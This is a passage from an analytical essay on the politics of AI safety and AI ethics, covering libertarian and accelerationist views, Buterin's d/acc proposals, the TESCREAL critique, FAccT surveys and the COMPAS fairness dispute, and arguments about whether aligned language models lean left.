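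Ordinary liability is known to deter too little when the damage could exceed what a company is worth. If a project has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, its expected harm is $100 billion. A company worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is at most $5 billion, and it has a twentieth of the incentive it should have to be careful. Hanson's penalties and compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, but only if small accidents come before large ones.

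Other libertarians oppose AI rules because they distrust whoever would write and enforce them. One worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms come to shape the rules that govern them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this case in June 2023 with an old comparison to Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers profited from the ban. He cast sincere AI safety campaigners as the Baptists, and large companies that want government protection from start-ups as the bootleggers.

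A second worry is state power. A government that decides who may train a model must monitor everyone with enough computers to train one, and it is unlikely to restrict itself. Buterin, who is much more worried about AI than Andreessen, expects any safety law to exempt the military by default, even though he considers militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI.

People in AI safety often reply that extinction, unlike a bad law, can't be reversed. This is a strong reply to complaints about cost and bureaucracy, but a weaker one to the fear of tyranny, because a government with a monopoly on advanced AI might also be permanent. Much of the dispute between libertarians is therefore about whether extinction or permanent tyranny is more likely.

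Yudkowsky has called himself a small-l libertarian, but the argument from harm has led him to support an international treaty against advanced AI development, enforced with military strikes if necessary. AE Studio's survey doesn't show how many alignment researchers with libertarian sympathies would accept such a treaty.

### Markets without libertarianism

Effective altruists have accepted much of this economics without adopting the libertarian label. They tend to favour taxing carbon over banning petrol cars, loosening planning rules over building public housing, and giving poor people cash over giving them services officials choose. They usually support free trade and more immigration. Many have also taken up Hanson's advice to "pull the rope sideways" in politics, which compares a dispute between two parties to a tug-of-war. A newcomer who joins either side will hardly affect the result,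 but one who pushes for a technical reform that neither side has thought about may meet little resistance.

Support for markets fits with a movement that leans heavily left and has few self-described libertarians, mainly because effective altruists defend markets by their results. A strict libertarian thinks taxing one person to buy malaria nets for another is wrong even if it saves lives, because the money belongs to the taxpayer. Most effective altruists would support the tax if it saves lives. They favor markets where markets make people better off, and foreign aid, pandemic preparation or a carbon tax where markets don't. This is roughly the outlook of an economist in a Democratic administration.

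A general preference for small, reversible reforms can also make effective altruists more willing to support strict rules on AI, since the arrival of superhuman AI would be a large and irreversible change.

### Effective accelerationism and the manifesto

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) formed on Twitter in 2022. Its main author, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos" and now runs a chip company called Extropic. Drawing on thermodynamics, Verdon argues that matter organises itself into living things and civilisations to capture and use more energy, and that markets and technology speed this process up. In his view, building AI quickly follows the universe's natural tendency, and trying to stop it is futile and harmful. According to the movement's founding text, e/acc has no particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

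Even if nature favours whatever uses more energy, people have no obligation to help it along, just as they have no obligation to help a forest fire spread. Many safety researchers would agree with Verdon that AI could transform civilisation very quickly. They disagree with him about whether anyone can steer the process, and about whether a future in which machines replaced humans would count as a success. Verdon and Buterin debated the first question in March 2026, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). The hosts summed up e/acc as the belief that going faster is the only path forward.

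Andreessen (2023) brought these ideas to a much larger audience that October with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can sustain it, because populations are shrinking and resources are limited. Following Hayek, he holds that free markets are the best way to produce technology, because no central planner could collect the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. He concludes that slowing technology or markets makes people poorer and sicker, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, a form of murder.

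Andreessen counts the deaths that delaying AI could cause, but not those that rushing it could cause. Suppose that having advanced AI a year earlier would save 10 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would still save lives on balance if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point (10 million ÷ 8 billion). This result doesn't depend on caring about future generations. People who think the risk is negligible will side with Andreessen, while those who put it at several per cent and think a year of safety work would reduce it noticeably will disagree with him.

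The manifesto's argument that innovation is naturally philanthropic has a similar gap. Andreessen bases it on the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture about 2% of the value of their inventions and everyone else gets the rest. But a company that collects a small fraction of the benefits may also pay for only a small fraction of the damage, which is the standard argument for regulation.

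Near the end of "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Andreessen lists the slogans of what he calls a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation, including "existential risk", "tech ethics", "sustainability" and "trust and safety". The list groups AI safety researchers with AI ethics researchers, though the two seldom agree, and he accuses both of spreading ideas that partly derive from Communism. He adds that the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people.

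Fortune (2023) read the manifesto as a defence of libertarian capitalism, and much of it is. But Andreessen also welcomes markets as the way to pay for welfare programmes and national defence, and praises Richard Nixon's government plan for 1,000 nuclear power stations. His list of more than fifty "patron saints" of techno-optimism includes Hayek, Verdon's pseudonym and Nick Land, a philosopher who helped to give neoreaction its theory, but also Bertrand Russell, a socialist, and Brad DeLong, an economist from Bill Clinton's Treasury. Toscano stresses another name on the list, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who later helped to write the Fascist manifesto. Andreessen does adapt some of Marinetti's lines about violence and struggle, but they date from 1909, before the Fascist manifesto, and a list that includes both Marinetti and Russell is weak evidence for any one political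 programme.

Andreessen has not moved towards safety since. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has helped fund Leading the Future, and on 1 January 2026 it reissued a 2023 conversation in which he and his co-founder Ben Horowitz discuss the manifesto.

### Buterin's defensive alternative

Buterin (2023) replied to Andreessen within six weeks in *My techno-optimism*. He agrees that technology has done enormous good and that the future could be far better than the present. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that companies maximising their profits will not find the right direction by themselves. People from both the AI safety and techno-optimist camps commented on drafts, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

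Buterin called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, especially against disease, hacking and disinformation, without giving anyone more power over them. In a pandemic this would mean good ventilation, cheap air tests and vaccines that any well-equipped clinic could make from published instructions, instead of lockdowns and mandates. His underlying political claim is that small communities can look after themselves when defence is easy, but that when attack is easy, people either fight until the strongest party rules or accept a permanent protector.

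Buterin disagrees with e/acc here because, in his view, it has no answer to a world where attackers have the advantage, or to AI systems that take power from humans in general. He disagrees with much of AI safety because it is willing to rely on central control. He argues that danger often comes from the centre, and cites the World Health Organization, which was slow to accept that Covid is airborne.

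Buterin wrote that the most compelling objection came from the AI safety community, where people argued that defensive technology might work if the world had fifty years, but that superintelligence might be only a few years away, in which case someone would also have to slow down the dangerous work. In his 2025 essay he accepted enough of this to propose two measures. The first is liability for the people who use AI, the companies that build it or offer it as a service, and perhaps the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks in the course of causing a catastrophe. Making owners liable would give everyone a reason to secure their computers.

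If liability proved too weak, he would build a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Every industrial AI chip would need weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. If a signature were missing, all the chips would stop. Because nobody could authorise one machine without authorising the rest, governments would find it hard to exempt their own armies.

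Any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which is a remarkable amount of power for a decentralist to propose creating. Buterin argues that the switch would treat everyone equally and not affect consumer devices. He also regards both measures as stopgaps, because AI that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

Buterin has kept to this position. In December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres, Buterin answered that building the emergency switch would be better than slowing AI down immediately, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*. A year later he criticised a strategy favoured by some people in AI safety, in which safety-minded laboratories race ahead of less trusted rivals and then press for a worldwide halt. He said such a race would leave decisions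 about superintelligence to very few people and make the laboratories distrust each other, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*. He would rather spread defensive tools and models that anyone can download.

D/acc has attracted people with different views. 80,000 Hours reports that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First set up a programme around the idea, and that its co-founder Matt Clifford called d/acc one of the most important ideas in the world. Clifford helped to lead the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Hanson joined Buterin for Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024).

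### The TESCREAL thesis

Some critics see all these quarrels as taking place within a single ideology. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the AI ethics institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, call it TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of superhuman AI fairly soon), cosmism (a close relative of extropianism), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres set out to explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, and they trace the ambition to eugenics.

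*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, outlines Gebru and Torres's argument linking these movements to eugenics. The first wave of eugenics began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. A second wave appeared in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvement within one generation. First-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism, and Gebru and Torres argue that the other movements descend from it or are closely tied to it. They say the movements also share hopes of utopia mixed with fears of apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes that include a fixation on IQ, and the support of very rich men.

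From this history, Gebru and Torres conclude that a system meant to do everything is unsafe from the start, because it has no defined purpose and engineers therefore cannot design proper tests for it. They also argue that talk of future extinction lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while their products harm people now, so they consider AI safety part of the problem. They acknowledge that many people who work on AGI don't hold the beliefs covered in this history.

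Some of the evidence is hard to dismiss. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In a 1996 message to the extropian list, Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised when the message resurfaced in January 2023, and the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words. Thiel's donations also show an overlap in people and money.

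The best-known reply is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* by Ozy Brennan, a writer in the effective altruist community. Brennan grants that the label captures something outsiders easily miss. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and Andreessen wants it to speed up, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely decide the future and that intelligent life can spread to the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant would notice that Democrats and Republicans all believe in elections and free speech. Brennan thinks Torres mistakes the shared premises of a debate for a creed that everyone in it holds. Many effective altruists fear advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman.

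Brennan also disputes that these movements sacrifice living people for a distant paradise. Large effective altruist funders support both present and future needs, and most people who work on AI risk expect the danger within their own lifetimes. Brennan concludes that the argument with Torres is mostly about facts, since anyone who expects AI to cause extinction in thirty years will put it ahead of climate change, whatever their philosophy. This goes a little too far, because the weight people give to future generations does affect how much a small risk of extinction matters to them. Brennan also deals mainly with Torres's own writings and says little about eugenics, so the essay does not refute the historical half of the thesis.

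That half has a different weakness, because eugenics also influenced many other movements and fields. The Fabian socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb supported it, and so did Madison Grant, a founder of American wildlife conservation. Sweden's Social Democrats ran a sterilisation programme for decades. Galton and his followers invented much of modern statistics, including correlation, which AI ethics researchers now use to detect discrimination. Nobody infers from this that a Swedish social democrat or a fairness researcher holds eugenic views. Gebru and Torres also cite present attitudes, but their evidence is largely statements by prominent individuals, which do not show how common such attitudes are among thousands of less prominent people.

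The thesis is more plausible as an explanation of a few founders' actions. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, recalls that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* alarmed Elon Musk in 2014, and that Musk then set out to build AGI himself. But computer scientists were already trying to build machines with human-level intelligence in the 1950s, and the companies now doing so have an obvious commercial motive.

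Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, similarly complains that people now treat conclusions rooted in these beliefs, such as that AI is the most transformative technology of all time, as settled fact, while the stranger beliefs go unmentioned. But someone who has never heard of the extropians can now conclude from watching what current systems do that AI will transform the economy.

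### From origins to present politics

A shared history explains a good deal about how people in AI safety talk, including their taste for prediction markets, their ease with the idea of digital minds, and perhaps their habit of looking for incentives where an AI ethics scholar would look for power. It is a poor guide to how they vote. Gebru and Torres's list of rich men who share these ideologies or their vision of the future includes both Thiel and Moskovitz, who have spent fortunes on opposite sides of American politics. It also includes Buterin and Andreessen, who disagree about whether AI should have an emergency brake. Ben Goertzel, once the Singularity Institute's director of research, also disagrees with Yudkowsky, calling his thesis that superhuman AI would kill everyone "extremely incorrect".

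Andreessen once described himself in his Twitter profile as a "TESCREAList", according to *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023). Torres also mentions an article in *The Washington Spectator* that presents the TESCREAL ideologies as the force behind Silicon Valley's turn to the right. But these ideas have circulated in the Bay Area since about 1990, and for decades its technology workers donated overwhelmingly to Democrats, so something else must have changed when some of their bosses moved towards Donald Trump.

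Libertarians are more common on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded, than in effective altruism, which also has roots in academic philosophy and global health charity. This is what one would expect if the extropians had passed on their politics along with their ideas, because LessWrong descends from them more directly. But even on LessWrong, more than twice as many people choose a label on the left as choose "libertarian".

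## What political commitments shape AI ethics scholarship?

AI ethics scholars are probably further left than machine learning researchers. Many of their best-known texts are critical scholarship, which attributes technology's harms to power structures such as racism, patriarchy, colonialism and capitalism. The closest thing to a poll of them is an optional question about politics in a survey about FAccT, which 54 people answered. The rest of the evidence comes from what they publish.

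### Fifty-four answers

For *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) emailed 918 authors, reviewers and organisers from the conference's 2018 to 2021 editions. Only 60 (6.5%) replied, and 54 described their politics. Two thirds chose "liberal", and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The rest wrote in their own label, most often "socialist".

Even if these 54 people were a random sample, conservatives and libertarians together could make up about 5% of the field. That is well below the 16% of machine learning researchers who placed themselves right of the midpoint in Dreksler and colleagues' survey. The difference from alignment researchers is less clear, because if 3.2% of AI ethics scholars were conservative, as in AE Studio's alignment survey, about one in six random samples of 54 would contain no conservatives. The lack of libertarians is better evidence of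 a difference, since at least a quarter of LessWrong respondents choose that label.

The sample was not random, and conservatives may have been less likely to answer. Anyone to the left of "liberal" had to write in a label, so some socialists may have chosen "liberal" instead. The five researchers who ran the survey all place themselves on the left too, and they began it believing that the conference needed more political variety.

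### Fairness in the liberal tradition

Much of the technical work on fair algorithms draws on liberal egalitarianism, the view that a just society protects individual rights and limits undeserved inequalities. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2017) connects this work to egalitarian political philosophy, starting with the question of what makes discrimination wrong.

One explanation of why discrimination is wrong is that the decision-maker holds a group in contempt. A statistical model feels no contempt, so on this account only its builders, or the people whose past decisions trained it, could be guilty of discrimination. Another explanation is that discrimination fails to treat people as individuals. By that standard every predictive model would be wrong, because two people with the same data always get the same score. An ordinary job test would be wrong too, since an employer who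 uses one is generalising from test scores to later performance. Binns concludes that "fairness" in machine learning is better understood as a placeholder for various ideas about equality.

Those ideas require different things in different settings. Everyone should have a vote regardless of talent, but most people accept that a job may go to the best-qualified applicant if everyone had a fair chance to compete. At an airport, searching all groups at the same rate may matter for social solidarity even if the groups differ in risk. A formula that suits hiring may therefore be wrong for border security.

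Binns also considers luck egalitarianism, which accepts inequalities that result from people's choices but not those that result from luck. COMPAS, a score that many American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, took account of crime in the defendant's family and neighbourhood. Nobody chooses their family, so a luck egalitarian would object to counting family crime even if it had no connection with race. But choices don't always justify a worse score, since someone might stay in a dangerous neighbourhood to improve it.

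*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) continues this approach, sorting the mathematical definitions of fairness by the doctrine of equal opportunity each expresses and drawing on philosophers and economists such as John Rawls, Ronald Dworkin and John Roemer. The politics of this strand are roughly mainstream centre-left. It aims to improve how courts, companies and markets treat people, without replacing them. Many conservatives would accept judging applicants by the same standard, but fewer would accept compensating people for bad luck.

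### From fairness to power

Other scholars think fairness is the wrong place to start. In *Data Science as Political Action*, Green (2018) responds to three things data scientists tend to say when someone challenges the politics of their work. By politics he means who gets what, not only parties and elections.

The first excuse is "I'm just an engineer." Green replies that technical designs can settle public questions much as laws do. In the 1920s, traffic engineers retimed signals to keep cars moving. They believed this served everyone, but it helped turn streets into places where pedestrians did not belong.

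He responds to the claim that data scientists should stay neutral by arguing that neutrality is impossible and that attempting it is conservative, in the sense of preserving existing arrangements. His main example is predictive policing, software that forecasts crime. Police records are skewed because officers have patrolled minority neighbourhoods more heavily, but better data would not solve the problem. Employers who withhold wages take more money than all other kinds of theft combined, but police rarely pursue them, so the software leaves this crime out. The software is also built on the assumption that more policing is the right response to crime. Anyone who builds it accepts these judgments, even if they don't notice.

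Finally, Green responds to data scientists who might accept all this but say that an imperfect improvement is better than none. He argues that people disagree about what counts as an improvement. In the name of "social good", some researchers have built tools to hold police accountable, while others have built tools to help police classify gang crimes.

These arguments do not by themselves lead to left-wing conclusions. A conservative engineer could agree that neutrality is impossible and then build predictive policing tools out of an open commitment to public order. Green accepts that data scientists will not all share one political vision but still asks them to adopt a politics of social justice. His examples include ending mass incarceration and expanding access to healthcare and shelter. That recommendation needs its own defence. Whether neutrality favours conservatives also depends on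 the country, since an engineer who goes along with existing arrangements in Denmark helps preserve a large welfare state.

A later version of the essay, in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), says that the aim is not to stop data science or discourage people from working on social problems.

In a 2020 essay in *Nature*, the computer scientist Pratyusha Kalluri summed up the power-centred approach as asking how AI shifts power, rather than whether it is good or fair. A face recognition system that worked equally well on everybody would pass most tests of fairness, but it would still give the police more power over the people they watch. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) describes a wider move among scholars from making AI fair or beneficial to analysing such power relations. Lazar studies automated systems that people use to decide what others may know, what they may have and what their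 options will be.

An interest in power is not necessarily radical. Liberals have long asked when one person may rule another, and power is libertarians' main concern. The scholars who follow Kalluri differ from libertarians mainly in that they worry about the power of companies at least as much as that of the state.

### One bail score, two verdicts

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, shows how people taking liberal and structural approaches can judge the same tool differently. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk 1.9 times as often as white defendants. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both were right, because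 they were using different definitions of fairness.

To see why the definitions conflict, suppose a court scores 1,000 defendants from each of two groups, and police later rearrest 400 from group A and 300 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk scores | 500 | 250 |
| Rearrests among high-risk defendants | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Low-risk scores | 500 | 750 |
| Rearrests among low-risk defendants | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
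| Defendants with no rearrest | 600 | 700 |
| High-risk scores among them | 200 (33%) | 100 (14%) |

Each score means the same thing in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But a person who is not rearrested is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk score in group A as in group B, which was ProPublica's complaint. The false positive rate is h(1 − v)/(1 − b), where h is the share of the group with high-risk scores, v is the share of those people whom police rearrest, and b is the group's overall rearrest rate. For group A that is 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 33%, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or 14%. For the scores to mean the same thing, the group with more rearrests must have more high-risk scores, so its members who are not rearrested are more likely to be wrongly scored as high-risk. Except in rare cases, such as perfect predictions or equal rearrest rates, no score can satisfy both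 definitions.

A liberal egalitarian would try to choose between the definitions and repair the tool. Wrongly jailing someone is a grave harm, which is a reason to care most about false positives. The score should not count crime in the defendant's family. The court should also ask why the rearrest rates differ, since past injustice or where police patrol may be the cause. The court may use the score if it passes these tests and leads to better treatment of defendants than unaided judges provide.

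*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green 2021) argues that this approach focuses too narrowly on the moment of decision. Green would reduce both the inequalities that make the groups' rearrest rates differ and the harm that follows from a bad score. If a high-risk score brought a reminder of the court date and a free bus ticket instead of jail, the 200 mistakes in group A would matter much less. On this view, a score that sends people to jail may be unacceptable even if its errors fall equally on both groups, because its apparent fairness lends legitimacy to an unjust system.

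This would leave the error rates in the table unchanged but make the errors less harmful. It also leaves a hard question about the 300 high-risk defendants in group A whom police did rearrest, some of whom may have hurt somebody. A conservative would probably begin with their victims, who hardly feature in either approach. The two approaches also overlap more than one would expect from their labels. Binns argues that the history behind unequal rearrest rates matters to what is fair, and Green draws on egalitarian philosophers.

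### Feminist, decolonial and abolitionist work

Feminist scholars of AI often begin with standpoint theory, which holds that a person's position in society affects what they can notice. Tafesse, Young and colleagues, in *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, trace the idea to the philosopher Sandra Harding and the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins. They add Kimberlé Crenshaw's theory of intersectionality, which holds that efforts against oppression fail if they consider only one kind of disadvantage at a time.

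The best-known application is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. An average for all women, or for all darker-skinned people, would have hidden much of the problem. People can accept this result without holding left-wing views, and companies quickly improved their systems. Political commitments do affect whether scholars see a more accurate system as a success or just a better tool for surveillance.

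Sasha Costanza-Chock's book *Design Justice* (2020) applies similar ideas to the design process. Costanza-Chock, who is transgender, describes airport body scanners that require an officer to select "male" or "female". The machine then flags any part of the body that departs from what its designers expected for that sex, so transgender passengers often face a search. Costanza-Chock proposes that the people who bear the burdens of a design should lead the work on it, rather than just being asked for comments.

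Standpoint theory can also go wrong in practice. Tafesse and colleagues interviewed and surveyed scholars of colour who attended FAccT, NeurIPS and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Some said others treated them as representatives of all vulnerable communities, regardless of their expertise. On one panel, the moderator asked the speakers of colour only about race. FAccT funded the study with a grant for research on diversity and inclusion, so both the institution and individual authors hold the commitment.

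Decolonial scholars study relations between countries. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac start from the idea that colonial patterns of power outlived the empires. They find such patterns where companies hire poorly paid workers in former colonies to label data, test products in countries with weak legal protections, or write international AI principles with little input from people in those countries. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tested its methods in Nigerian and Kenyan elections. They want researchers to learn from the communities that technology affects instead of only teaching them. Mohamed and Isaac worked at Google-owned DeepMind, so even decolonial scholarship comes partly from within the industry.

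Some scholars conclude that nobody should build certain systems. In 2020 more than a thousand researchers and others signed an open letter against publishing a study that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. They argued that courts and police had produced racially biased data on who counts as a criminal, so no technical fix could make such a system fair. Luke Stark has compared face recognition to plutonium, and Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) offers what its subtitle calls "abolitionist tools".

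Such calls often come from people who also want to abolish prisons or shrink police forces, but some of the technologies they target have opponents on the right too. In 2019 Jim Jordan, one of the most conservative Republicans in Congress, argued for a pause in the government's use of face recognition because he feared for civil liberties.

### What do ordinary FAccT papers contain?

Laufer and colleagues also examined everything FAccT published from 2018 to 2021, coding 224 papers and abstracts by hand. Of these, 69% dealt with fairness, 26% with transparency and 26% with accountability, and a paper could count in more than one category. About 61% were science or engineering papers, and about 30% were in the humanities, social sciences or arts.

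Most of the fairness papers were about unequal outcomes between social groups. Few dealt with fair procedures, or with fairness as proportionality, in which people get what they have earned. Conservatives tend to favour proportionality, so its rarity is some evidence that the field leans away from conservatism. However, the papers on accountability mostly proposed technical audits and industry standards, which are not radical measures, and contained little about regulation.

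Laufer and colleagues also counted words that psychologists associate with the five moral foundations. They found 48,473 of them in the papers.

| Foundation | Share of moral words | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 53.5% | fair, trust, bias, discrimination |
| Loyalty | 19.1% | group, community, company |
| Authority | 18.8% | order, protect, police |
| Care | 16.7% | health, protect, harm |
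| Sanctity | 3.8% | body, organic, drug |

The shares add up to about 112%, perhaps because some words, such as "protect", belong to two foundations. Laufer and colleagues treat the results as suggestive evidence that FAccT papers centre on care and fairness, which American liberals also stress. This evidence is very weak, because "fair" and "bias" are technical terms at a conference with "fairness" in its name, and a paper attacking the whole idea of algorithmic fairness would use them just as often. The loyalty and authority scores are no more reliable, since "group" usually refers to a demographic group and "order" may have nothing to do with obedience.

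*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) examined whether the field's papers live up to its ideals, using four years of papers from FAccT and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. It recorded whether each paper dealt with concrete uses or people's experiences, whether it considered marginalised groups, and whether it named them. Most papers had commendable goals but treated such groups shallowly. This criticism comes from the left, and it suggests that the typical paper is much less radical than the field's famous books.

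All of this evidence is getting old. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of what counts as safety in published research, includes 691 FAccT papers from 2022 to 2025, over three times as many as the 186 full papers in Laufer and colleagues' study. FAccT's politics may have changed as it grew, and no comparable analysis of values covers the later papers. *Whose Safety?* also shows how small this field is. Of the 69,290 papers it counts across ten conferences and six years, only 1,708 (2.5%) appeared at venues devoted to ethics and society.

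The survey responses at least show that the community was arguing about its politics in 2022. One respondent told Laufer and colleagues that some members saw incremental change as progress while others believed "the only meaningful progress will be revolutionary". Some respondents wanted more attention to capitalism and power. Others complained that colleagues viewed research through ideology instead of science, or spoke of engineers with open disdain.

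### The charge of corporate capture

Several scholars think that FAccT is too close to the industry it studies. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) notes that the conference's sponsors in 2021 included Google DeepMind, Facebook AI, Microsoft, IBM, Twitter and OpenAI, as well as several charitable foundations. At least nine members of the steering committee worked for technology firms. The paper argues that companies gain a reputation for taking ethics seriously, while the conference loses the independence to confront them.

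Their main example is a 2021 FAccT paper about Pymetrics, a company that sold hiring software. Applicants completed a set of tasks, and a model scored how closely they resembled an employer's successful staff. Researchers at Northeastern University checked the software against the "four-fifths" rule in American employment guidelines and found that it complied. Under that rule, no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's rate, so if half of male applicants pass, at least 40% of female applicants must pass too.

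Pymetrics had paid the university team and set the criteria for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including its chief executive. The company later advertised its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues also object that the test itself leaves out whether employers should have this kind of power over applicants, and whether a certificate of fairness mainly protects employers from lawsuits. A hiring tool, like a bail score, can therefore pass the liberal test and fail the structural one.

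The university team had disclosed the payments and the limits on the audit, and stated in its paper that Pymetrics did not alter the methods or results. Outsiders could not have inspected the company's code without its cooperation. Young and colleagues accept that the researchers were open about the arrangement, and they do not show that the result was wrong. Their stronger evidence comes from medicine, where reviews have repeatedly found that company-funded trials tend to favour the sponsor, even when the methods are sound. FAccT introduced more detailed funding disclosures in 2022, but Young and colleagues want the conference to go further and give advocates and activists a much larger place, perhaps a majority.

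Estrada (2020) argues in *Ideal theory in AI ethics* that scholars from different disciplines can easily agree that fairness is good, so they compare models of fairness and avoid harder arguments about what is happening in the world. According to Estrada, these scholars tend to like technology, rarely call for bans, and neglect the labour conditions behind the industry's profits. Estrada thinks that AI ethics has struggled to face capitalism as a cause of oppression, and that scholars have little reason to criticise those who support their work.

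These critics combine worries about conflicts of interest, which are not left-wing in themselves, with a case against capitalism or for political activism. If they are right about the influence of money, FAccT papers may understate how hostile their authors are to the industry. But authors who want to please critical reviewers may also say more about oppression than they believe.

### Dissent from outside the left

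In 2020, NeurIPS began asking authors to describe the broader impact of their work, and ethics experts reviewed papers that the technical reviewers had flagged. That December, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, objected on Twitter to the rejection of papers after such reviews. He asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias and why it was policing the ethics of technical papers at all. A bitter quarrel followed, with one side alleging bigotry and the other "cancel culture."

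Domingos had a point about bias. If ethics reviewers come from a community like the one Laufer and colleagues surveyed, few of them will be conservative, and people who share an outlook may mistake it for common sense. But this is a better argument for a politically mixed panel and written rules than for having no review. Medical researchers have accepted ethics review for decades, and reviewers of any political view can object when someone has collected private data without consent.

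Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022), in *Atomist or Holist?*, see disputes over AI ethics as a clash between two outlooks. Atomists keep facts and values apart. They think of themselves as puzzle solvers, value personal autonomy and prefer to coordinate people through markets and incentives. Holists believe that values influence all of science. They see data scientists as stewards with a duty to society, and are more willing to limit a colleague's freedom to protect vulnerable people. Atomists fear that holism could lead to dogma and totalitarianism, while holists fear that atomism could lead to rule by unaccountable technicians.

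Greene and colleagues associate atomism with liberalism and libertarianism, and holism with feminism and communitarianism, which stresses people's ties to their communities. The two camps do not correspond to Republicans and Democrats. Most machine learning researchers lean left, so many of the atomists among them must too. A left-leaning scientist who wants conferences to judge only the mathematics is defending an old liberal idea that science and politics should be separate. Of the three researchers, one is mostly an atomist, one mostly a holist and one in between.

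Religious conservatives can be holists too. The Southern Baptists' public policy arm published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in 2019. Its signatories hold that only humans are made in God's image, so people must never hand moral responsibility to a machine. They also call for developers to reduce bias, and they reject sexual uses of AI. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) also argues from human dignity and warns against leaving power over AI to a few companies. These texts share several concerns with FAccT papers, including bias, surveillance and the treatment of workers, but base them on a view of human nature that most secular scholars would reject. This religious tradition has had little presence at the main AI ethics conferences.

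### Are alignment's own norms left-leaning?

AI companies commonly aim to make language models helpful, harmless and honest. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model with these qualities must lean left.

Hagendorff argues that a successfully aligned model will agree with the left more often than with the right, for three reasons. First, to train a model to be harmless, developers must decide what counts as harm, and they usually include hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment of minorities, the harms progressives care about most. Second, to train it to be honest, they must train it to follow the best evidence, and people on the far right are more likely to reject that evidence on climate change and vaccines. Third, developers' guidelines omit values that conservatives stress, such as loyalty, authority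 and sanctity. Hagendorff concludes that researchers who call this a bias to remove are in effect arguing against alignment.

Part of Hagendorff's argument is persuasive. No developer can define harm without making a moral judgment, and a model that gave false claims about vaccines the same weight as true ones would be balanced but dishonest. Hagendorff also cites Fulay and colleagues (2024), who found that training models to prefer true statements moved them to the political left.

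But that study supports a narrower conclusion, because the leftward lean was strongest on subjects such as climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or even reversed on taxes and the death penalty. If honesty itself favoured the left, the direction of the lean should not depend so much on the subject. An honest model must also contradict some people on the left, for instance about the safety of genetically modified food. Facts alone cannot settle many political disputes, such as how high taxes should be.

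The argument about harm has a similar weakness. A Catholic conservative may regard abortion as the gravest harm, and may count pornography and family breakdown as harms too. If such a person trained a model to be harmless, it could lean right on those questions. Developers chose a definition of harm that appeals to progressives, which explains why their models might lean left but does not make the lean inevitable.

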